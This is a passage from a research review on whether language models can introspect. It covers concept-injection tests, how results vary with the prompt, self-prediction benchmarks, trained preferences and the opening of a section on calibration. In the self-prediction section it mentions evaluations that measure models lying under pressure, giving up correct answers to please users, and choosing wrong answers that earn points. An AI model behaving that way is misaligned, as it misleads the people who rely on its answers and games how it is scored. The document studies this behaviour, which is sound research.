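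A high score after training on the task does not show that the ability was there before, because detecting a known kind of injection is an easy problem. Fonseca Rivera and Africa make this precise with a simplified model. If ordinary activations vary around their average like a bell curve with covariance Σ, an ideal observer who knows the injected vector v can reach

d′ = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v).

Here α is again the injection's strength. According to the formula, an injection is easy to detect if it is large compared with the normal variation in its direction. The ideal observer needs only a weighted sum of the activations and a threshold, which fine-tuning can easily supply. In the trained Gemma 2, detection rose from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2, much as this account predicts.

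How far a trained ability extends is more informative. After Ferrara trained the same kind of models that had failed to report pain, the models named the condition correctly on every new task. But when Ferrara trained models on some directions and tested them on others, the models named the new directions in at most 6% of cases. These models had learned to name a few familiar patterns without gaining general access to their states.

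Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models generalised to new concepts, but only within limits. The researchers calculated concept vectors for Gemma 2 in ten other ways. The trained model detected 64% to 96% of the vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more to those used in training, and at most 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3. They conclude that the model had learned to detect certain directions, not anomalies in general.

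The evidence for this is less decisive than it seems. Training taught the model to answer no to random vectors, so it may have learned to ignore unfamiliar directions. The vectors it missed may also represent their concepts poorly. And Zou and colleagues found similar selectivity in models without this training, which located concept vectors but scored below chance on random vectors of the same length.

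Fonseca Rivera and Africa also looked for signs of the ability in the model before training. In the trained Gemma 2, different injections turn towards a shared direction as they pass through the layers, and this direction leads the model to report a detection. A simple formula can predict where an injected vector ends up, and it works nearly as well for the untrained model. The researchers infer that training redirected an existing process. But this process only carries an injection's effects forward, as any network of this kind would, and when they supplied its result from the untrained model to the trained one, the trained model did not report a detection. The untrained model therefore had the information about an injection but lacked the link to a report.

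A trained detector can still meet Lindsey's criteria of accuracy, grounding and internality. But where a mechanism came from matters for judging what a model can do without training on the task. The prompt, the suppression of refusal and the affirming preference pairs are the best evidence of this, because they contained no examples of the task. The single vector is the next best evidence, and the heavily fine-tuned models are mainly evidence of what can be taught.

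### Ranking untrained models

Models can rank very differently before and after training. Of the seven models, Llama 3 8B had the highest detection rate before training and the lowest after it, while Gemma 2 9B rose from a rate of zero to the third highest. The rank correlation between the before and after scores is about 0.1. However, the scores before training were all so low that their order means little.

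Scores after training depend partly on how well the training method suits each model, as the Llama series shows, so they aren't a neutral measure of hidden ability either. Using the same prompt for every model doesn't solve this, because the explanatory text that helped Qwen biased Llama-3.3-70B so strongly toward answering yes that its false positive rate reached 97%.

A fairer comparison would tune a small change separately for each model, such as a prompt or a single vector, and then compare detection at the same false positive rate, with enough control trials to measure that rate. Until someone does this for many models, a low score in an ordinary injection test is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, and a difference between two low scores is weak evidence of which model is more introspective.

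## Whether the ability holds when prompts and concepts change

Most injection scores come from one question and a short list of words. If another question or list gives very different results, a score reflects performance on that test rather than a general ability. Larger models' performance might also drop less when the question or list changes, an advantage that a single score would not show.

### Seven ways of asking

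*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares seven prompts on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, keeping the injection settings fixed within each model.

| Prompt | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Explains the set-up and asks whether the model detects an injected thought | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Alternative | Adds that a model that detects nothing should talk about a concept of its choice | Moderate detection, no false positives |
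| Sceptical | Claims that only 20% of trials have an injection and asks for caution | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Anti-reward | Rewards detection but penalises any mention of a concept | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Structured | Requires a fixed format such as "Detection: Yes" | Detection drops in Gemma but not in Qwen |
| Hints | Describes injections as strong associations | Fewer detections and more false positives in both models |
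| Unprompted | Asks whether the model notices anything unusual, without mentioning injections | Fewer detections and more false positives in both models |

An injection might make a model more likely to talk about the concept, and claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to do so. The alternative and anti-reward prompts test this explanation. The alternative prompt lets the model talk about the concept without making that claim, and the anti-reward prompt discourages it from mentioning the concept at all. Detection persisted with both prompts, so this explanation is unlikely. The slightly altered prompt on which Opus 4.1 scored 18% used the same alternative wording.

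Opus 4.1 did much worse when Lindsey left out the explanation of the experiment and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?". It said yes in 42% of 50 trials with an injection, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that it had recognised an injected thought. If its success rate were still 20%, as with the original prompt, a result this low would occur in only about one in 800 sets of 50 trials. It also said yes in 20% of trials without an injection, whereas the original prompt had produced no false positives. Lindsey suggests that the explanation primes the model to detect injections, and that the ability may be present to a lesser degree without it.

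### Who is speaking, and for how long

The same Gemma study varied the form of the dialogue. Gemma detected fewer injections when the researchers removed the role labels or put the question to the "user" instead of the assistant, but it still made no false claims. It made false claims when the prompt told a story about a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob, or asked for a scene in which an AI reports its internal state. A story can plausibly include an AI that notices a planted thought even when nothing has been injected into the model.

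Small details in the prompt matter too, as the false reports of apples under "Trial 30" showed. Larger trial numbers also raised Gemma's detection rate slightly, but they hardly affected which concepts it detected best. The average rank correlation between trial numbers was 0.88.

Prompt length had a strong effect in a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. Lederman and Mahowald gave Qwen a transcript of the injection test with another model and asked whether that model had received an injection. They injected the concept into Qwen itself, which had no evidence about the other model. At many layers, Qwen still answered yes about as often as when they asked about its own state, so its yes answers at those layers are poor evidence of introspection.

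At some earlier layers, Qwen said yes much more often when asked about itself than when asked about another model. The first version of *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* took this gap as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. The authors then rewrote the long transcript prompt, which had asked about another model, to ask about Qwen. Detection at these layers fell to roughly the same level as when the prompt asked about another model, so most of the gap seems to come from prompt length. A short question about another model also got many more yes answers than the long one, though often significantly fewer than the short question about Qwen. The authors say they have lost confidence in their earlier interpretation.

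### Which concepts a model notices

Gemma's detection rate averaged 38.2% but varied widely between concepts. In 100 trials for each of 500 concepts, it detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. Chance cannot produce this spread, because if every concept had a true rate of 38.2%, nearly all the measured rates would lie between 24% and 53%.

Gemma tended to detect injected concepts that were concrete and distinctive, such as garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions. The concepts it never detected include abstract ones, such as irony and karma, and ordinary things, such as pillows and silk. Some of these still affected its output. When "irony" was injected, Gemma's response denied any injection and then compared the model to a character in a philosophical joke.

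Opus 4.1 had a different profile. Lindsey tested it on 50 concepts in each of several categories, and it did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", though it had some success in every category. Its score also required it to name the concept correctly, whereas Gemma's rates count detection alone, so the two profiles are not strictly comparable. If the difference is real, a list of abstract words would favour Opus 4.1, and Gemma would benefit from a list of foods and animals.

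Even concept lists of the same general kind can give different averages. Based on the published figures for Gemma, the standard deviation between concepts appears to be roughly 30 points. The average over 50 random concepts would then have a standard error of about 30/√50 ≈ 4 points, and the averages from two such lists would typically differ by about 5 points on the same model. Running more trials per concept does not remove this error.

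The ability also extends, less reliably, to vectors that represent no known concept. Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength that worked for concepts. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at strength 4. The words Opus 4.1 then claimed to notice, such as "Pennsylvania" and "water", followed no clear pattern, so it may have detected a real disturbance and made up the content.

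### Noticing without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models in general detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On their account, when a model names the right concept, it is because the injection pushes its output towards that word. They tested 821 concepts (Lindsey's 50 and 771 other nouns) in about 61,600 injection trials on Qwen3-235B and 26,300 on Llama 3.1 405B.

| Model | Highest detection rate | Highest rate of correct naming |
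|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% (layer 30) | 13.9% (layer 70) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% (layer 30) | 12.9% (layer 30) |

"Apple" was the most common specific wrong guess in both models, making up about three quarters of Qwen's and 21.3% of Llama's. It may be a default word for Qwen, which gives it a 97% probability when asked simply to name a word. Llama gives it only 0.01%, so Llama's preference for "apple" needs another explanation. In both models, the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and positive than the concepts they replaced.

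The authors argue that if detection were sensitive to content, wrong guesses would resemble the injected concept. However, their grader accepted loosely related answers as correct, such as "weather" for "lightning", so the remaining wrong answers were bound to be unrelated. A single word dominated Qwen's wrong guesses, which is better evidence because it shows that most of them did not depend on the concept.

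Three further experiments tested whether a model's ability to detect an injected concept can change separately from its ability to name it. In the first, the authors replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the name of the concept, for example "Bread.", before asking about injected thoughts. With this hint, neither model claimed an injection on trials without one. On injection trials, the hint improved naming more than detection at every layer. For Llama at layer 40, detection rose from 28.7% to 36.5% and correct naming from 8.1% to 17.4%, so the share of detections with the right name rose from 28% to 48%.

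The improvement in naming is unsurprising because the hint supplies the answer in plain text. The second experiment avoided this problem by ending the injection before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but at layers 50 to 90 Qwen mentioned the concept much less often than when the injection continued. This range includes layer 70, where Qwen named concepts best, so the injection's continuing influence on Qwen's words probably accounts for much of its best naming score.

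The third experiment measured when Qwen named a concept in its answer. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words. Correct names appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 words when it was at layer 35. The first word often showed whether Qwen claimed to detect anything. These results fit a process in which the model first detects a disturbance and then guesses the concept, producing the right word only if the injection has time to override its default guess.

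Work on Gemma used a different method and also supports the separation between detecting an injected concept and naming it. Resetting the gates behind the model's default "No" answer cut detection by about three quarters. When the response was prefilled with a claim of detection, the same change reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection was also highest when concepts were injected in the middle layers, while naming kept improving as the injection moved towards the late layers.

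One result suggests that the separation is incomplete. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that prompts that made Qwen2.5-Coder-32B more sensitive to injections also tended to make the injected concept easier to recover from the model (correlation 0.68). Lederman and Mahowald reply that information about a concept can persist in a model without reaching whatever mechanism detects the injection.

The other result comes from *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that take images as well as text. The researchers showed Gemma-3-27B a plain grey image and asked what it saw, whether it had an injected thought, and what the thought was. It named the exact concept in 31.3% of trials. When they kept the same injection but asked for the first word that came to mind, it produced the concept in only 3.3%. If the injection only made the model more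 likely to output the word, we would expect the two rates to be closer. But the question about thoughts may itself make the word more likely, since a model that has just claimed an injection must name some concept and has few other candidates.

Even if noticing is a separate ability, it may not be specific to injections. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, four open models often reported an injection when a prompt had only pushed them towards a concept, even when instructed to distinguish the two. A single misplaced word did not have this effect in Lederman and Mahowald's first experiment, so the models do not report every oddity in a text as an injection.

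### Whether larger models are less fragile

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* relies on weak evidence when it takes the result for the structured prompt as a sign that introspection is more robust in larger models. If size made no difference, the larger of two models would still come out as more robust half the time. Gemma and Qwen also differ in their training data and post-training, and Qwen is larger only by total parameters. The two models differed in robustness on only one of the seven prompts, and two of the others hurt both models' performance.

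The test with images casts further doubt on this result. It also required a fixed format with three labelled fields, yet Gemma detected 44.7% of injections at the layer used in the earlier study. The two studies scaled their injections differently, and one added an image, but a fixed format evidently does not always suppress Gemma's detection. Its failure on the structured prompt may come from the details of that prompt.

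Gemma's performance also depended on the image and the wording of the prompt. When a picture of an unrelated object replaced the grey image, detection fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, and the share of trials in which Gemma both detected and named the concept without claiming to see it fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. With a reworded prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects when nothing had been injected. It then offered associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple. With the original wording, it had made three false reports in 972 trials.

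Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested five other models with 4 to 35 billion parameters and found that larger models did not consistently perform better. Qwen3.5-35B, the largest, detected 28.0% of injections and named the exact concept in 6.0% of trials. It named the concept more often (10.7%) when simply asked for the first word that came to mind. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61.3% of injections, more than any other model, but named the exact concept in only 3.3% of trials. These models come from several families, so the comparison cannot rule out a benefit of size within one family.

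Fragility is also hard to compare when models start from different scores. Adding a visible object lowered Gemma's score on the combined measure by 32 points. It lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's by only 1.4 points, from 4.7% to 3.3%, but that score was already close to zero. A fair test would use several sizes from one family, choose a setting at which each model clearly succeeds, and compare the proportion of its success that remains after each change of prompt. Nobody has published such a comparison for the seven prompts.

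### What one score can stand for

Which of two models is better can depend on what the researcher counts, even when detection rates are high and false positives are few. Qwen3-235B leads Llama 3.1 405B by 22 points in detection but by only 1 point in correct naming. If Lederman and Mahowald are right about how naming works, even that 1-point lead may reflect how easily an injection steers each model's words.

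A low score may reflect the prompt more than the model, as Opus 4.1's two successes in 50 trials show. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing every model on the same concepts with several prompts, and reporting detection, naming and false positives separately for each prompt.

Averaging over more prompts and concepts would measure injection detection better, but not necessarily introspection. The prefill experiment showed that the most effective layer for an injection in Opus 4.1 differs between tasks. Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation is that several separate circuits each support one narrow ability, and finds no evidence of a general mechanism that could answer arbitrary questions about a model's thoughts. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), which tests models' knowledge of their own behaviour, likewise reports that performance does not readily transfer across models or tasks. A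 model's injection score is therefore a poor guide to how well it would report its confidence, its intentions or the reasons for its answers.

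## Predicting and describing one's own behaviour

Researchers can also test a model's self-knowledge by asking how it would respond in some situation and then putting it in that situation. The test needs only the model's answers, so outside researchers can run it on commercial models whose activations they cannot access.

A model's predictions about its own behaviour show self-knowledge only if they fit that behaviour better than they fit the behaviour of other models. Suppose a model correctly predicts that it will score higher on geography questions than on professional law questions. If nearly every other model has the same strengths, it could have made this prediction from a general idea of which subjects are hard for AI assistants. This matters when measuring the effect of size, because a larger model probably knows more about most things, including AI assistants.

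### Self-prediction and its critics

In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than another model with the same information did. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that outsiders lack. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that a model could gain this advantage without representing any of its internal states. It could simulate its own response by running part of the computation that would produce it.

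Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) were more sceptical in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They found that a model's advantage in reporting its own judgments about language came largely from similarity, because similar models predict each other well and a model is most similar to itself. In a second paper that year, Song and colleagues proposed a stricter standard for introspection, which requires a self-report to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

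Introspect-Bench, the benchmark in *Me, Myself, and π*, compares models without fine-tuning them. It has four tasks:

- predicting a particular word of one's own answer
- predicting what one would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step
- recognising which of several similar prompts led to a text one has written
- writing clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of oneself to guess

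On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). According to the main text, the comparison was with all the other models, but according to a figure caption, it was with the best-scoring ones. The second comparison would provide stronger evidence, because the best-scoring models would be harder to outperform.

Larger models did not consistently score higher when compared across developers. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 66.7%, just behind the leader, Grok 4.1 Fast, while Hermes 4 405B came last with 55.8%. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o Mini on all four tasks, the only hint within one family that size helps. Three generations of Gemini Flash scored between 61.5% and 62.6%, so newer models were barely better.

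These scores mix self-knowledge with other abilities. Every model scored above 90% on the clue game, which mainly requires skill with words. A model that phrases its answers predictably can also predict them more easily. The margin over outside predictors is more relevant to self-knowledge, and the researchers report that it held for models with quite different overall scores.

They also found that GPT-5.2 could anticipate the results of its own reasoning. When they asked it to predict what it would decide about a dilemma after reasoning, its prediction was closer to its eventual decision than its immediate answer was. However, the question may simply have led it to consider the dilemma more carefully. In Qwen3-32B, the same kind of question spread attention more evenly over the prompt, which they conjecture leads to a broader analysis. Asking how a typical AI model would decide after reasoning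 would help to tell these two explanations apart.

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave models example sentences with labels derived from the models' own activations, then asked them to label new sentences. *Can LLMs Introspect?* trained a simple classifier on the sentences' initial word representations, before any layer had processed them. The classifier was at least as accurate as the models, so the task did not require access to later activations. When the paper replaced the labels with arbitrary ones unrelated to meaning, the models were barely more accurate than if they had always chosen the most common label. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B gave similar results, so the larger model showed no sign of better access to its activations.

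The same objection applies to a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which models predicted how strongly a remembered fact competed with a false claim in the prompt. When predicting the strength of the remembered fact as one of three levels, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time. This result shows that a label computed from a model's activations may still be easy to guess from the text. The objection does not directly affect Introspect-Bench, where models predict open-ended answers that vary widely between models.

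### Asking about "you" and about AI in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their predictions about AI agents in general. Their nine evaluations measured behaviour such as discriminating between applicants, lying under pressure and choosing wrong answers that earn more points. Each evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user insisted on a different one.

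The model predicts this rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A score of 1 would mean the predicted rates rise and fall exactly in step with the measured ones. A model that predicts 0% for every condition scores zero, even if its actual rates are low, because it has not identified the conditions in which the behaviour is more common.

| What the model sees | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general | Average of other models' predictions about themselves |
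|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Seeing the questions improved the model's predictions, but asking it about itself rather than about AI agents in general did not. With the exact questions, the difference between the two kinds of prediction (self minus general) was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.03. The last column somewhat overstates how well other models predict, because averaging several predictions removes some of their errors. A fairer comparison uses each model's answers separately, and these had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

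The researchers also asked six models to predict how each of the six, identified by name, would do on a test of general knowledge. When given only a description, the models predicted their own results no better than the other models' results. Each of the other five models predicted Llama 3.3 70B's results better (0.29 to 0.50) than Llama itself did (0.07).

When the models saw the exact questions, their predictions about another named model matched their own behaviour (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Reading a question seems to start the computation that would answer it, and this influences the prediction whichever model it is about. This may be how a model can predict itself better than other models can in a test like Binder's, without knowing which tendencies are its own.

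Asking about "you" did have one consistent effect, on behaviours where a high rate is harmful. For these, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. In a separate check of the wording, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar interpret the zeros as statements of policy ("I would not") rather than the estimates of frequency the question asked for.

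A lack of self-knowledge is only informative if there is something particular to know. The researchers estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own as

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation possible given the measurement noise. For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 56%. The measured share ranges from about 4% on general knowledge, where the same subjects are hard for different models, to about 97% on one test of whether an airline agent breaks company policy. In some evaluations, therefore, there was a lot for models to know about themselves.

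The models may know a little about their own behaviour. After the researchers accounted for the other models' average behaviour, predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). This correlation could also come from general insight into the questions that the other models' behaviour doesn't reflect.

### Frontier models on the same test

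Blandfort and Pawar ran the test on six small to mid-size models and on three frontier models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each frontier model with reasoning off and with low reasoning. The averages in the next table cover every evaluation on which a model's behaviour varied enough to score. The last column shows how much better a model's predictions, made from the exact questions, matched its own behaviour than the smaller models' behaviour.

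| Models | About itself, from a description | About itself, from exact questions | About AI in general, from exact questions | Advantage for own behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to mid-size | +0.04 | +0.23 | +0.30 | +0.09 |
| Frontier, reasoning off | −0.02 | +0.21 | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Frontier, low reasoning | +0.04 | +0.33 | +0.34 | +0.03 |

The researchers compared the two groups directly on only the four evaluations where both could be scored reliably. The frontier models' self-reports were 0.02 better, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so the study detected no gain, but a moderate one remains possible. Before scoring the test data, the researchers had set a limit of 0.05 for claiming that frontier models have no meaningful advantage, and the interval extends well beyond it.

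The choice of evaluations weakens the result further. The four evaluations covered general knowledge, cheating for points, sycophancy and discrimination. Only about 4% of the measurable variation in the first and 10% in the second is specific to a model, so even perfect self-knowledge would add very little to predictions based on general knowledge. Much more of the variation in discrimination is model-specific, but the researchers had to exclude five of the twelve model settings because the measurements were too noisy, which left only two of the three frontier models. The evaluations of agents would have been more informative, but some frontier models behaved so consistently in them that there was no variation to predict.

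Reasoning mostly improved predictions, but it did not make them more specific to the model. With reasoning on, the score for predictions from the exact questions rose by 0.19 for DeepSeek and 0.06 for GPT-5.5, and fell by 0.03 for Claude. The scores for the same models' predictions about AI agents in general changed by +0.28, +0.26 and −0.05 respectively. Reasoning apparently helps a model work out how AI assistants in general would react to a question.

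Across all twelve settings, models with higher general-knowledge scores tended to give more accurate self-reports from descriptions (correlation 0.48, p ≈ 0.12), which is the one sign that capability could matter. But the settings cover only nine separate models, because the three frontier models each count twice, and the trend could easily be due to chance. For predictions from the exact questions, the correlation was only 0.04.

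Training can improve self-prediction more clearly than capability does. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own tendency to answer "yes", and all four became better at predicting it. The training also changed the behaviour, so a model could end up describing how it behaved before training. This hardly mattered for Gemma, whose behaviour barely changed. The gains did not transfer broadly to other behaviours, or from predicting single answers to predicting general tendencies.

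Before the training, two of the models could already predict this tendency well, with correlations of about 0.76. The researchers chose this tendency because it varies widely between models, so the correlations are hard to reconcile with a general lack of self-knowledge. They would be good evidence of self-knowledge if the two models' predictions matched other models' behaviour much less closely.

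### Reporting preferences acquired in training

General knowledge cannot help a model to describe preferences that researchers have chosen at random. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used such preferences to study Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, for example between two hotels that differ in noise, room size, guest rating, age and distance to the centre. A character's preference consists of five weights, and the value of an option x is

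U(x) = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where pᵢ is the weight of attribute i, xᵢ is its value, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range. The model saw only the correct choices during training, never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it to report how heavily it had weighted each attribute.

They then compared three sets of weights: those they had chosen, those that best explained the model's choices, and those the model reported. Decision performance is the correlation between the first two sets. Faithfulness is the correlation between the last two, so a model can be faithful even if it has learned the wrong preferences.

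Before this training, every model except the smallest scored above chance on faithfulness, and faithfulness rose with model size. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the models used common sense both to choose and to describe their choices. Nearly anyone would prefer a quiet hotel with good ratings, so a model that chooses one can correctly report caring about noise without examining how it chose.

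Common sense could also explain the rise with size. Let c stand for the common-sense weights, and suppose that a model's choices and reports both follow them, with unrelated errors. Then

faithfulness = corr(choices, c) × corr(reports, c)

If both correlations are 0.5, faithfulness is 0.25. If both are 0.8 in a larger model, faithfulness rises to 0.64, although neither model has any information specific to itself.

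This explanation fits the collapse in the 32B model's faithfulness early in training. The model's choices moved towards the random preferences, so reports that still followed common sense would no longer match them. But the collapse would also occur if the model had real knowledge of its original preferences that had become out of date.

Atkinson and colleagues did not test their suggestion. Researchers could test it by comparing how well each untrained model's reports match its own choices and other models' choices for the same characters. If the reports matched both equally well, common sense would be enough to explain the size effect. If they matched the model's own choices better, and this advantage grew with size, larger models would probably know more about themselves.

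After training, faithfulness no longer rose steadily with model size. All the models learned to make the right choices, with decision performance of about 0.9, but only the 32B model began to regain its initial faithfulness. The 4B and 8B models fell below chance, so their reports tended to be the opposite of their actual preferences. Guessing from common sense would not produce this result, because random preferences agree with common sense about as often as they conflict with it.

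In a separate run with better training settings, the 32B model became much more faithful between two checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | about 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model had thus learned most of the preferences well before it could report them, and it received no training on reports. Its final score is not comparable with those of the smaller models, because the researchers chose the settings for this run from 15 random combinations, partly by how faithful the model became, and did no such search for the size comparison.

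A second model family, Gemma-4, gave some support for an effect of size. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 configurations across the E4B and 31B models, and only runs with the 31B model combined good decisions with high faithfulness. In these runs, faithfulness either rose along with decision performance or stayed low, without the delay seen in Qwen.

But the 14B Qwen model shows that size may not be the main constraint. It failed to report its preferences when the researchers trained all 40 layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports became much more faithful, whereas training only later layers did not help. Preferences may need to be stored early enough in the network for the parts that produce reports to use them. On this account, a larger model is more likely to store them early enough, but a smaller one can also report them if training puts them there.

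Further evidence suggests that the faithful reports depended on the same weights as the choices. The researchers trained 32 pairs of small adapters, with one adapter in each pair trained on the faithful checkpoint and the other on the unfaithful one. For each adapter, they estimated how much each component contributed to choices and to reports. The average similarity between these two sets of contributions was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. This supports the claim that the faithful reports meet Lindsey's grounding requirement, although the two groups overlapped too much for the measure to classify every model.

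### Claims of experience

Some studies ask models whether they have experiences. A rising trend in these studies means that models claim experiences more often, which does not necessarily mean that they introspect more accurately. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven commercial models to focus on their own act of focusing, then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. Another model judged whether each answer claimed an experience. The paper reports that newer and larger models generally made such claims more often.

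The published rates offer little support for a trend. Five of the seven models claimed an experience in all 50 trials, so the rates cannot show any differences between them. Of the other two, Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 66% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96%. These are successive releases from the same line, so comparing them gives some evidence about recency but does not isolate the effect of size.

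Even a clear trend would show only that some models are more willing to claim experiences. Nobody knows whether a model has experiences, so this test, unlike an injection test, has no control trials in which a "yes" is known to be wrong. If claims rise from 66% to 96%, accuracy could have improved, worsened or stayed the same.

The rates also depend heavily on the prompt. Without the instruction to focus, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 never claimed an experience, but Claude Opus 4 did in every trial. When the researchers asked Opus 4 for ideas about consciousness before asking about its experience, its rate fell to 22%. They attribute the drop to the word "consciousness" triggering a disclaimer that the model learned in post-training. If they are right, newer models could claim experiences more often just because their developers trained them differently.

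Such claims do not require training as an assistant. Berg and colleagues cite Perez and colleagues (2023), who found that a 52-billion-parameter base model very consistently agreed with statements such as "I have phenomenal consciousness". This is unsurprising, since people wrote most of its training text.

Berg and colleagues also changed the activity of features related to deception and role-play in Llama 3.3 70B. The model nearly always said it was conscious when they suppressed these features, and seldom did when they amplified them. The model may be more honest when it claims consciousness, or the same features may help to produce the denials it learned in post-training. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right without an independent way to establish whether the model's claims are true.

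### Do the size results conflict?

The studies seem to disagree about size, but they asked models for different kinds of information and had different ways of checking it.

| Test | What the model reports | Can general knowledge help? | Result for larger or newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blandfort and Pawar | How often it behaves in a certain way | Yes, and controls show how much | No detectable gain |
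| Atkinson and colleagues, before training | The weights behind its choices | Yes, without a control | Faithfulness rises with size |
| Atkinson and colleagues, after training | Random weights learned from choices | No | Only models of about 30B succeed |
| Berg and colleagues | Whether it has an experience | The truth is unknown | More claims in the newer of two Gemini models |

The rise in faithfulness before training is compatible with the frontier result. Blandfort and Pawar control for general knowledge about AI assistants, but the Qwen3 comparison does not control for knowledge of what people usually prefer. If the common-sense explanation is right, larger Qwen3 models were better at describing ordinary preferences, which their own choices happened to match.

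The results after training are a more serious challenge, because random preferences rule out this explanation. But the two studies cover different ranges of size. Blandfort and Pawar's group of small to mid-size models includes Llama 3.3 70B, which has more than twice as many parameters as the largest Qwen3 model in the other study. Both results could be correct if self-description improves up to about 30 billion parameters and changes little after that.

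The kind of knowledge also differs. Atkinson and colleagues trained one narrow set of preferences into each model, and the training may have stored them where the model could use them for reports. A model's tendency to give in to pushback comes from all of its training and shows only across many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the model represents how often it gives in. If so, a model of any size would have no representation of that rate to base a report on.

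Researchers could test these explanations by training random preferences into several models of one family, from a few billion parameters to frontier scale, and searching equally thoroughly for good settings at each size. If faithfulness stopped rising at about 30 billion parameters, the difference in size range would explain much of the disagreement. If faithfulness kept rising but the same models remained poor at predicting their ordinary behaviour, the difference in the kind of knowledge would explain more of it.

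## Confidence in one's own answers

A language model assigns a probability to every answer it gives, and researchers can compare that probability with whether the answer is right. They did this for years before anyone tested models with concept injection, so the results are the oldest evidence on how size and post-training affect something resembling self-knowledge.

### What calibration measures

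A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

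Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 90% confidence and gets 40 right, then answers 50 more with 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 points in the first bin and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 5%.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A second model that gives 70% confidence to every answer, and is right 70% of the time, has an ECE of zero. For this reason, *Truth in Contrast* (2026) interprets ECE together with other measures, including AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model has an AUROC of 0.62, and the second has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

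AUROC plays much the same role here as sensitivity in the injection test. It doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence, so a model can become badly overconfident without getting any worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Early results on size

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to each option's letter as its confidence in that option. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell as model size increased and when the prompt included solved examples. Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, and even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely.

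For open questions, the researchers used two other measures. The first, P(True), measures a model's confidence in a particular answer. The model proposes an answer, sees it again labelled as a "proposed answer", and chooses between "True" and "False". Without examples, the probability of "True" usually stayed near 50%, but with examples it was reasonably well calibrated. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size.

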